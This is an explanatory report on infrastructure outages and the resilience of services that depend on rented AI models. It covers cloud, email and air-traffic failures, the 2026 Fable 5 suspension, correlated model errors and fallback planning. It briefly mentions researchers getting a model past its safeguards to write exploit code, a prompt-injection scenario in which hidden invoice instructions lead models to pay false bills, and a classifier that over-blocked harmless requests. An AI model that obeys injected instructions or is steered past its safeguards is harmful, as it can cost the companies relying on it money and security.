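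Hospitals had cash as a buffer, and by March 20 the federal government had added to it by advancing $2.5 billion in payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, according to SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024). More than 80 percent of hospitals in the survey said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60 percent of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Those roughly 480 hospitals were together short at least $480 million a day, so the advances would have covered them alone for about five days. Other hospitals, doctors and pharmacies also needed money.

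The advances were loans against future claims. The American Hospital Association complained that the government could offer them only for limited periods and amounts, with very high interest once repayment was due. Most of the missing income was presumably only delayed, because insurers still owed it. But an organization can go bankrupt while waiting for money it is owed, and hospitals could not recover the staff time they had spent on claims.

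The association says the harm varied with a provider's cash reserves, its backup vendors and how heavily it relied on Change. These factors closely match the buffer, substitutes and dependence share. A hospital that had plenty of cash and a contract with a second clearinghouse could wait for the restart, while a small practice with neither might have trouble paying its staff.

### The fire at Daejeon

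South Korea's government runs some 1,600 computer systems from three data centers, and about 40 percent of those systems were at the one in Daejeon. On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium battery in that center's backup power supply exploded as workers were replacing it. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours.

The government first reported that the fire had stopped 647 systems and destroyed 96 of them, and later raised the count of stopped systems to 709. The affected services included the main public website (Government24), tax and financial services, and the national system for reporting infectious diseases.

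Officials told reporters that they had backup data for 95 of the 96 destroyed systems, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. But The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had standby servers ready to take over, and that only 4.3 percent of servers at the whole Daejeon site did. The government could therefore rebuild most of the systems but could not keep them running in the meantime. Some services that ran from the other two centers continued.

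| Days after the fire | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2 | Engineers had restarted more than half of the site's network equipment |
| 15 | 238 of 709 systems were running |
| 27 | About 450 of 709 systems were running |

The fire left most of the 709 systems undamaged, but two-thirds of them were still down after two weeks. Most of the disruption therefore came from intact systems that engineers had to restart in stages and check. The government had expected to need up to a month for the 96 destroyed systems alone. By October 23, police had booked five people for professional negligence, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

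The remaining destroyed system was G-Drive, where officials stored their work documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* says 125,000 officials used it, which is about 7 gigabytes each. An interior ministry official said G-Drive was too large to back up. This excuse is unconvincing because 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each would hold one copy, although a reliable backup also needs servers, software and staff. Officials lost any files they had not also saved elsewhere.

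### The outages of autumn 2026

Google's data center near London lost power on October 20, 2026, even though it had two main power lines, a third on standby, batteries and a bank of generators. According to Google Cloud's incident report (2026), workers had disconnected one main line for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The controller that should have started the generators sent no start signal, because its sensor was on the far side of the open switch and still detected voltage on the disconnected line. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors, so the two had a common-cause failure.

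The batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Staff restored power to the server halls 80 minutes after the servers went down, but then had to check the storage disks before letting customers' work resume. Most customers waited a little over six hours in total. Google's London region has three zones, and when customers' work moved automatically from the failed zone to the other two, it overloaded them. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warned of this kind of congestion.

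Revolut, a digital bank, had problems with card payments, cash withdrawals and transfers across Europe. Customers of Lloyds and HSBC also had trouble accessing their accounts. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that some people abroad could not access their money, and that the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales was down all morning. A family business that delivers vegetables could not download its orders.

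Three weeks later, on November 12, Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes how a software fix from July had left a hidden defect in the gateway, the servers that pass users' requests to the service. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was already out of use when Microsoft's systems moved traffic for Teams, its chat and meetings service, from another gateway to this one. Under the extra load, the defect made servers freeze. Each frozen server's work went to the others, and in less than two hours more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

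People could still use Teams for most of the outage, and British police asked anyone with an urgent concern to call. AI assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic could not reach users' Microsoft mail and returned errors. CNA lists the failure among recent outages that affected financial firms, though banks do not usually send payments by email.

The mail system had its own buffer, because it normally retries delivery for 24 hours. Microsoft extended this to 48 hours and found that no business messages were permanently lost, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). With the original limit, a slightly longer outage might have lost some.

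On November 13 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures nationwide for almost five hours. A flood of data had disrupted radio and radar at 17 of its 22 main control centers. Controllers still had enough working radio and radar to safely land the nearly 3,500 aircraft in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Airlines canceled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the stop. TMZ's *Massive Nationwide Ground Stop Cause Revealed After Flight Chaos* (2026) reports that 1.5 million passengers were affected and that delays and cancellations lasted three days.

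L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fiber cable. The FAA had not yet confirmed this when KSL reported it in *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*.

Then on November 16 a software bug slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase. The fault was in the bank's own equipment, and its customers were affected even though no outside supplier had failed. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* notes that other banks' customers had trouble only when they dealt with Chase.

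Nobody has found a common cause for the November outages, although so many failures in one month led people to suspect a connection. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies involved said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Google's failure began with a cable, Microsoft's with a software defect, and the FAA's apparently with routers.

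Each failure followed a repair, an upgrade or some other routine change, and at Google and Microsoft the change had left less spare capacity than usual. Safeguards also helped to cause or spread the damage. Google's automatic transfers overloaded healthy zones, Microsoft's overloaded healthy servers, and the Daejeon fire started in a backup battery.

### Comparing the failures

The four measures differ greatly between these cases, even though all of them began with computers that stopped working.

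| System | Dependence share | Substitutes | Buffer | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder | Fresh-food warehouses at Morrisons, staff scheduling at Starbucks | Backup systems, pen and paper | Food already in stores, days for fresh produce | Within days for Sainsbury's, three weeks for Starbucks |
| Change Healthcare | One in three US patient records | Manual claims, rival clearinghouses | Cash and government advances | Incomplete after more than two weeks |
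| Daejeon | About 40 percent of government systems | Some services at two other centers | None for online services | Under two-thirds of systems after 27 days |
| Google Cloud, London | Most of Revolut's services | Other zones, other banks' cards, cash | About five minutes of battery power | Six hours for most customers |
| Microsoft 365 | Work email in 74 countries | Teams, telephone | 24 hours of delivery attempts, then 48 | Almost 24 hours |
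| FAA network | 17 of 22 main control centers | Remaining radio and radar | Fuel in aircraft already flying | Under five hours |

The number of people affected is a poor guide to the harm. Microsoft's outage reached far more countries than the attack on Change Healthcare, but an office can usually manage for a day without email, while a hospital without income will eventually be unable to pay its nurses. Harm also varied among people who relied on the same system. A Revolut customer with a second bank's card could still buy lunch, while one abroad with only a Revolut card had no access to money until the service returned.

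### Why the harm stayed limited

None of these failures caused anything like the North Korean famine, or even the nerve disease that spread in Cuba, mainly because physical supplies were intact. Morrisons had food, hospitals had drugs and the airlines had aircraft. They had lost information about where goods should go or who owed money to whom. The invented town was in the same position when its granary keeper died. The organizations that ran the failed systems had also survived, with staff, money and strong reasons to restart them.

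Most of the 2026 outages lasted less than a day, which limited the harm, partly by keeping backlogs small. Suppose the benefits office loses its AI model for one day and falls behind by 600 claims. When the model returns, caseworkers can only keep up with new claims during normal hours. If overtime lets them decide another 100 a day, they need six working days to catch up. An outage of 20 working days would leave a backlog of 12,000 claims, which would take 120 working days, or almost six months, to clear. Similarly, Morrisons was missing stock information for four days and had emptier shelves for more than two months.

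Emergency credit got some American hospitals through a longer stoppage. It could work because the government expected insurers to pay the delayed claims eventually. A lender would have had much less reason to help Rome after 455, because the taxes from Africa were not coming back. Credit also does not help people who need the service itself, such as a patient waiting for an insurer's approval.

Manual work was most successful where each task was small and local. A Starbucks manager knows the baristas in one store and can write down their hours. Hospital staff had a harder job because an insurer also had to receive and process each claim. Most hospitals told the association that their workarounds took a lot of labor. Most people can replace a card payment only if they are carrying cash. Korean officials who had saved their documents only on G-Drive had to reconstruct them from memory, old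 emails and whatever other people had kept.

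## How have AI providers failed, and could several fail together?

On July 21, 2026, Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable AI models, started returning errors around midday in Europe. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), engineers had a fix in place 28 minutes after the company first reported the problem and closed the incident 20 minutes later. A caseworker in London who relied on the model would have lost it only briefly.

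AI providers have many short failures like this one, but two events in 2026 were more serious. In June, a government order cut off nearly all users of two models for two weeks or more, and in September, three providers had problems on the same morning.

### How often the services fail

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted days of major disruption at four AI apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. It used American reports from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, and counted a day if an app received more than ten times its usual number of reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

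This would mean that Claude had a major disruption on more than two days in five, but the real rate was probably lower. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* explains that Ookla compared each day's reports with the app's own median, and that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. Suppose an app's median is 20 reports a day because few people used it for most of the period. If its users then multiply fifteenfold, an ordinary day brings 300 reports, above the threshold of 200. Claude's growth may therefore account for some of its 39 disruption days. It does not explain the whole increase, because the other three apps had 12 disruption days in early 2026, while all four together had only 6 a year earlier.

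The number of complaints also doesn't show how long a service was down. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports 90-day uptime of 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. Most offices could tolerate that much downtime, especially if it were spread over short outages, but a card payment system could not.

A request depends on a login service, a network and the software that directs it to a model, as well as on the application, the model and the cloud. If three such layers each work 99.8 percent of the time and fail independently, all three work at once 99.4 percent of the time. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues that AI is becoming a deeper single point of failure than cloud computing alone, because customers are exposed to the cloud provider's failures as well as the AI provider's.

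### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern behind it.

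Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq called the government's order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

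The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were right, the order removed very little danger.

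Customers had almost no warning. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that sessions already under way began to fail, and that the model disappeared at once from Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 within hours. A copy of its status log in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the model stayed off for 18 days and 19 hours. Meanwhile, custom agents that had used Fable 5 ran on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. The log lists the incident as minor. Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, also moved its customers' agents and workflows to Opus 4.8, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) says the customers did not have to do anything.

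Opus 4.8 was a good but imperfect substitute for Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Claude Marketplaces. The older model failed about 31 tasks in 100 instead of 20. The payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day. Anthropic estimates that a team would have taken more than two months to do this by hand. A company halfway through such a job on June 12 would have lost much more than one that used its agent to summarize meetings.

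Mythos 5 users may have had more to lose, because Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding vulnerabilities. But they had used it for only three days, and some presumably still had access to its predecessor, Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

The timing also limited the harm. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) pointed out that the models had only just become available, so probably no European company had built its whole business around them. No benefits office could have started using Fable 5 to draft its decisions and cut its staff as a result within three days. A year later, the same order could have affected many customers who had rewritten their instructions and reduced their staff to suit the model. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, those customers would also have had to switch to another provider.

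The models came back in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. As with North Korean rations, how long users waited depended partly on how important they were to the government.

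Fable 5 was also slightly worse when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, so harmless coding requests were blocked more often. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic questions about biology.

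### September 3, 2026

Less than three months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had outages at the same time. xAI is the part of the rocket company SpaceX that makes the chatbot Grok. The table combines times from Notebookcheck, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The reported times differ most for OpenAI. ITPro gives its outage as about 14:43 to 16:15, while Notebookcheck gives 14:58 to 16:55. The table uses the earlier start and the later end.

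| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis data center |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

All three companies had incidents open for about an hour and a half, but not every user lost all three services for that long. OpenAI applied a first fix after 34 minutes, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*. Schoon (2026) reported that day in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that most Claude models were working again by 15:49, but not Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

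Some news reports counted Gemini as a fourth failure. Complaints about it rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15, just after ChatGPT's trouble began. But Google never reported an outage, and Downdetector received only around 500 reports about Gemini while reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000. Gemini may have slowed under extra demand, or people may have assumed that every chatbot was broken.

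Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally. These big cloud and network companies were the most obvious places to look for a shared cause.

SpaceX's data center in Memphis is a better candidate, at least for two of the three. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* quotes the company's apology to Grok's users and to the unnamed partners who rent its computers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two computing centers, Colossus and Colossus II, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. ITPro reports that the deal covered all of the first Colossus.

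Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other. A shared failure in Memphis seems likely, but neither company has confirmed it. Claude's errors began slightly earlier, though one company may have noticed the problem sooner than the other. Anthropic has not said whose infrastructure failed, and it also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If only part of Anthropic's service ran in Memphis, that might explain why some Claude models took longer to recover than others.

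ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to the others. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. But demand may have been rising anyway, because the working day was starting in California. OpenAI also began to recover while Claude and Grok were still down and their users still needed an alternative. A sudden rush could have triggered the routing error, just as extra traffic exposed a hidden defect in Microsoft's mail gateway that November. OpenAI has not explained what caused the error, so the idea remains unproven.

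eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that no company has linked the incidents. For a customer who had signed up with two of the three, the cause made little difference that morning.

### How much safer is a second provider?

Suppose two providers are each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

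Suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that stops both. This shared cause keeps both down 0.1 percent of the time. Each is also down 0.9 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, and these failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or about 0.008 percent. In total, both are down about 0.11 percent of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, which is almost eleven times as much as if all their failures were independent.

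| Share of each provider's downtime with a common cause | Both down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1 percent | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10 percent | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50 percent | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

A third provider would help very little if the shared cause stopped all three. If a tenth of downtime had a shared cause, a third provider would reduce the nine and a half hours only to about 8.8, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from that cause. NASA's paper on common-cause failures described this limit for backups in general. But even when half of all downtime has a shared cause, adding a second provider halves the time a customer spends without any service.

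The uptime figures for ChatGPT and Claude give a rough idea of how surprising September 3 was. If the two failed independently at those rates, they would be down at the same time for an average of 3 minutes in 90 days. Outages tend to last longer than that, so this shared downtime would come from rare but longer overlaps. If every outage lasted two hours, one of ChatGPT's would overlap one of Claude's by chance about once in five years. If all the outages happened during the same eight hours of the day, when most people are working, an overlap would happen about once in 21 months.

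If Grok failed about as often as the other two, outages at all three providers would overlap by chance only about once in 700 years, or once in 80 years if outages happened only in those eight hours. These figures are crude because they depend on the assumed length of an outage and on how companies measure uptime. Still, they suggest that at least two of the failures had something in common, which fits the evidence from Memphis.

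If Claude and Grok did fail together, the chance that an unrelated ChatGPT outage would overlap theirs was about 1 to 3 percent. That makes overload a little more plausible, but the evidence is weak because Claude probably has several outages a quarter, and one will eventually coincide with a ChatGPT outage by chance.

### Shared computers and displaced users

If the Memphis outage did stop both Claude and Grok, a bank that used one and kept the other as its backup had two contracts that depended on the same data center, much like an agency that buys OpenAI's models both directly and through IBM. The bank could not easily have known this beforehand, because the filing does not show how much of Claude's work runs there. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot assess their risk or how likely another such failure is when providers do not explain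 what caused the last one.

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can also cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice. That is long enough to prevent a sudden outage, but perhaps not long enough to replace capacity that costs $1.25 billion a month. A dispute between the two competitors could therefore leave Anthropic's customers with slower or more restricted service, even if every computer still works.

Users who switch from a failed provider could cause a second failure, even if the providers shared no computers. Suppose three providers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 130. If one fails and half of its customers move, the other two receive 125 each and keep working. If all its customers move, the other two receive 150 each and become overloaded. One of them may fail first, which sends still more requests to the last.

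The best-prepared customers could make this worse. A person who finds ChatGPT down may wait a few minutes before trying Gemini, but software can switch thousands of agents to another provider within seconds. Automatic switching helps the company that set it up, as long as not too many others have done the same.

### Orders from one government

Engineers can usually find and repair technical faults within hours, but a government order lasts until officials decide to lift it. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 450 hours in June. At the rate Notebookcheck's figures show, Claude's website would take more than eight years to accumulate that much downtime.

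The June order affected one company, but if every model Anthropic tested could write the code that worried the government, a consistent rule would have covered models from several companies. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

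Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are all American companies, so the same officials can give orders to all of them. Customers abroad have the most reason to worry, because the June order targeted foreigners and American organizations were the first to get a model back. But American customers can lose access too. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, says the president told federal agencies in February to stop using its models and warns that restrictions like those in June could return.

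A government is unlikely to switch off every leading model at once, because its own agencies and companies would suffer. The June order left older models available, and most customers could carry on under a similar order. An order covering all the newest models from several companies is more plausible, particularly after a serious cyberattack. Customers would then face a common-cause failure that spare computing capacity could not fix.

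### Different models, similar mistakes

Two providers can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so we might expect the models to share some mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four possible answers and the models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree 33 percent of the time.

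Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. This matters because customers will usually want the most accurate model as their backup.

Some of the agreement may come from faults in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models may both give the right one, and this counts as a shared mistake. Newer models also make fewer errors on such questions, so the 60 percent figure may no longer hold. The figure measures only how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

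Suppose a benefits office asks models from two companies to assign each of 1,000 claims one of four payment rates, and both models get the same 20 claims wrong. If they choose the same wrong rate for 60 percent of those claims, they will agree on 12. If the office paid automatically whenever the models agreed, it would pay those 12 people the wrong amount without warning. It would notice the other eight because the models would disagree.

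Criminals could exploit similar weaknesses. They might hide instructions to an AI model in an invoice, a technique called prompt injection, and send it to companies that use different providers. If the trick worked on several models, the companies using them could all pay a false bill on the same day, while every provider reported normal service.

### When a model keeps answering but gets worse

An outage is usually easy to notice. Shelby describes a less visible problem, silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the expected format, but more of its answers are wrong. The cause may be a change in the cases it handles or an update by the provider.

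In Shelby's example, a lender gradually takes on a new group of customers whom its credit-scoring model does not assess well. The model still scores every application promptly, so monitors that check whether it is running show no problem while the lender's decisions get worse. British financial firms must set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, but if a firm defines that limit only in hours of downtime, a bad model can run for months without breaching it.

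To detect the problem, the lender needs to check whether its applicants have changed and whether the model's predictions come true. If the model gives a group of borrowers a 5 percent risk of default, about 5 percent of them should eventually fail to repay. But the lender may have to wait a year or more to find out. A warehouse operator can detect a bad sales forecast much sooner, because it will have too much or too little stock within weeks.

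Substitute models can cause silent degradation too. In June, some requests to Fable 5 quietly went to Opus 4.8, according to The State of AI. This kept people working, but a user unaware of the change might have trusted the older model with a task that only the newer one did well. After Fable 5 returned, Cosmic kept the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 on that model unless customers switched them back. A customer who missed the notice could have kept using the substitute long after the emergency ended.

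Unattended agents can spread mistakes especially fast. If an ordering agent starts requesting pallets instead of boxes, it could send hundreds of wrong orders overnight. A person approving each order would probably notice a small shop requesting 40 pallets of soup, though smaller errors are much easier to miss.

Suppose 3 percent of the benefits office's decisions are wrong. Its provider then updates the model, which begins to misread one kind of income, and the error rate rises to 5 percent. The office decides 1,000 claims a day, so it now makes 20 more mistakes a day. An inspector who rechecks 100 decisions would expect to find five errors instead of three. But even at the old error rate, such a check would find five or more errors almost one time in five, so the inspector might reasonably put the result down to chance.

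If the office takes 60 working days to discover the problem, it will have made 1,200 extra wrong decisions, scattered among 60,000. Its 40 caseworkers can check 1,000 drafts a day, so reviewing all of them would take the whole staff another 60 working days, during which nobody would be deciding new claims. If the office knew what had gone wrong, it could shorten the review by checking only the claims of people with the kind of income that the model misread. After an outage, it would at least have a complete list of the people still waiting.

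## What could keep essential services running when a provider fails?

A benefits office can't store an AI model's answers in advance, so its only buffer is how long its claimants can wait. Most of its preparations have to provide a substitute for the model or speed up the restart.

A claims office can wait out a short outage. If its AI model stops for one hour of an eight-hour day, the office falls 75 claims behind and can catch up with a day's overtime. A company that screens card payments has only seconds to check each one, so it needs a substitute that is already running.

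### A second provider

To use a second provider as a backup, a customer needs a contract with that provider and instructions it has tested on the provider's model. It usually also needs a gateway, a program that sends requests to one provider and switches to another if the first fails. The switch can go wrong if the second model has no record of what the first was working on.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 switches between providers. They planted an invented fact early in each conversation, cut off the first provider at a chosen point, then asked the second provider's model about the fact. The model recalled it 99.2 percent of the time when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the user's latest message.

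The second result was bound to be poor, because the model had never seen the fact. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells a gateway, call this the industry's standard method. But they also say that popular gateways resend the same request, which in the usual format already contains the whole conversation. The danger is therefore greatest for customers whose records exist only on the failed provider's machines. The test measured memory, but not whether the second model would decide a claim as well as the first.

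Switching providers is harder in the middle of a long job. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) explains that a long session builds up gigabytes of working memory on the provider's chips, and a second provider has to reprocess the whole session to rebuild it. This matters little for a benefits claim, which is short. If an agent is halfway through paying 300 invoices, the worse problem is that its replacement may be unable to tell which ones have already been paid.

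Gateways can also make a small failure bigger. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a stress test in which a provider had a momentary fault while 100 agents were using it. They all retried at the same fixed interval, which overloaded the provider each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. To prevent this, each program should wait longer after every failed attempt and add a random delay to spread out the retries.

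Another fault in their tests was harder to notice because every request appeared to succeed. Two processes read the same conversation, each added a message, and each saved its own version, so the second save erased the first message. In a benefits office, the lost message could be a claimant's note about a change in income. A gateway is also a new single point of failure, since a customer that sends everything through it loses access to both providers if it stops.

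One way to find such faults early is to use both suppliers every day. Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several clouds at once, and The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports the company's claim that this keeps payments moving when one cloud has trouble. Daily use can also reveal faults that would go unnoticed in an idle standby. Google's generators in London, for example, stood ready for a power cut but never received the signal to start when the power failed.

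The main cost of using several cloud providers is spare capacity. If a company uses two and either must be able to take over all the work, it pays for twice the capacity it needs. With three, any two of which can handle all the work, it pays for one and a half times what it needs. Adding providers also doesn't protect against the failure of something they share, such as a data center.

### Models and computers in reserve

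An open-weight model on an organization's own computers keeps working even when every outside provider is down, and if the model stops, the organization is in charge of restarting it. But the organization has to maintain the computers and employ someone who can run them, and a fire or power cut in its building could stop the model.

The benefits office would not need many machines. If each took two minutes to read a file and draft a decision, the office would need five to process 1,000 files in an eight-hour working day, or two if they could also run overnight. A payments company couldn't save money this way, because it can't leave a shopper's card payment until the morning.

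The local model may also be weaker. If its drafts need more correction and each of the office's 40 caseworkers can check only 15 a day instead of 25, the office will decide 600 claims a day, which is still more than the 400 it could decide by hand. When Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, many customers similarly kept working with an older model, though they rented that one from Anthropic too.

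A customer that doesn't want to own computers can reserve capacity with a second provider. If its main provider fails, it won't have to compete for capacity with other customers affected by the same failure. The customer may pay for machines it rarely uses, so it could reserve only enough for its most urgent work.

A provider that sells reservations for backup capacity might promise the same spare machines to several customers, expecting that they will rarely need them at the same time. If a large competitor stops operating, those customers will all need the machines at once, as depositors all want their money in a bank panic. A customer therefore needs to know whether it is buying particular machines or only a place in a queue. Even dedicated machines are no help if a government orders the provider to withdraw the model that runs on them.

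### Copies, staff and simpler software

The benefits office could restart faster if it regularly saved portable copies of its case files, its instructions to the model, its records of past decisions and a set of test claims somewhere its provider doesn't control. This is probably the cheapest protection. South Korean officials who had kept documents only on G-Drive had nothing to restore after the fire, even if they had other computers to use.

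Copies of data go out of date. A contract can secure the right to take data away, but someone still has to test whether it loads elsewhere.

Staff who can do the work by hand can substitute for a failed model, and keeping them also lowers the dependence share. They are most expensive if an organization keeps enough of them to replace the model completely. They also lose skills they don't practice. A caseworker who has spent three years only checking the model's drafts may have forgotten how to decide a difficult claim, and new recruits may never have learned.

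European bank regulators have a related worry, that firms will outsource so many functions they become "empty shells". *Beyond Outsourcing*, published by Mondaq, reports that the European Banking Authority kept its rule against this when it updated its guidelines in September 2026. The guidelines don't cover information technology services, so they don't apply directly to a rented AI model, but a bank can also become an empty shell by replacing its staff with software.

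Simpler software can keep a reduced service running when people are too slow to do the work themselves. If a fraud model fails, a payments company could approve small purchases by established customers and hold unusual ones. A warehouse could repeat last week's orders. These simple rules would make more mistakes than the AI system and would need updating as criminals and customers change their habits.

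### A trustworthy model can still be irreplaceable

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby argues that most rules and standards for AI focus on whether a system is trustworthy, meaning accurate, fair, well documented and properly supervised. Resilience depends on whether the service can continue without the system. An office could be unable to work when its model stops, even if the model had passed every test of fairness and accuracy.

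An office can become more dependent on an AI model because the model is trustworthy. It will keep its experienced caseworkers while it doubts the model, but has good reason to let them go once the model has worked well for years. Families who could rely on a Qing granary had a similar reason to sell their spare grain.

Shelby also blames the way companies divide the work. A committee on AI ethics or model risk may approve a system without consulting the people responsible for keeping services running, and the two groups rarely share a list of the systems in use. A supplier may also have added AI to a product the company already owned, so neither group knows it is there.

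His framework therefore starts by listing every AI system that each important service uses, then ranks each use by its criticality (how much damage its loss would do) and by how easily the organization could manage without it. A use is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced version, such as manual work or fixed rules. It is "irreducible" if it has no workable alternative.

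The combinations give four tiers. The table applies them to invented uses in the benefits office.

| Tier | Criticality | If the model stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable alternative | Drafting decisions, with no tested second model and too few people to work by hand |
| 2 | High | Another model or a reduced service takes over | Drafting decisions, with caseworkers who can handle the urgent claims |
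| 3 | Low | No workable alternative | Reading old handwritten records for an occasional inquiry |
| 4 | Low | Another model takes over easily | Writing the staff newsletter |

Shelby wants organizations to move uses out of Tier 1 and rehearse the alternatives in Tier 2. Tier 3 needs watching because a minor use can become important. If the office began using the handwriting model to check everybody's pension record, its loss would delay thousands of payments. Tier 4 needs only ordinary monitoring.

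The ranking depends on whether the alternative works. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if an organization has written it down but no longer has the people or skills to use it. In one of his examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the bank has scrapped the old rules, the model belongs in Tier 1 even if the emergency plan still mentions them.

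The categories are rough, since an office could put the same use in Tier 1 or Tier 2 depending on how long it thinks people can wait. Shelby acknowledges that measuring the time and effort needed for a replacement would be better. He also reports no trial of the framework in a real company. The framework is mainly useful for getting managers to ask who would do the work if a provider failed tomorrow.

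### What the benefits office could afford

Suppose 300 of the office's 1,000 daily claims come from people who have no other money for food or rent. Its 40 caseworkers can decide 400 claims a day by hand, so they could handle all the urgent ones and 100 others. The remaining 600 people would have to wait, but they would all have some other money to live on.

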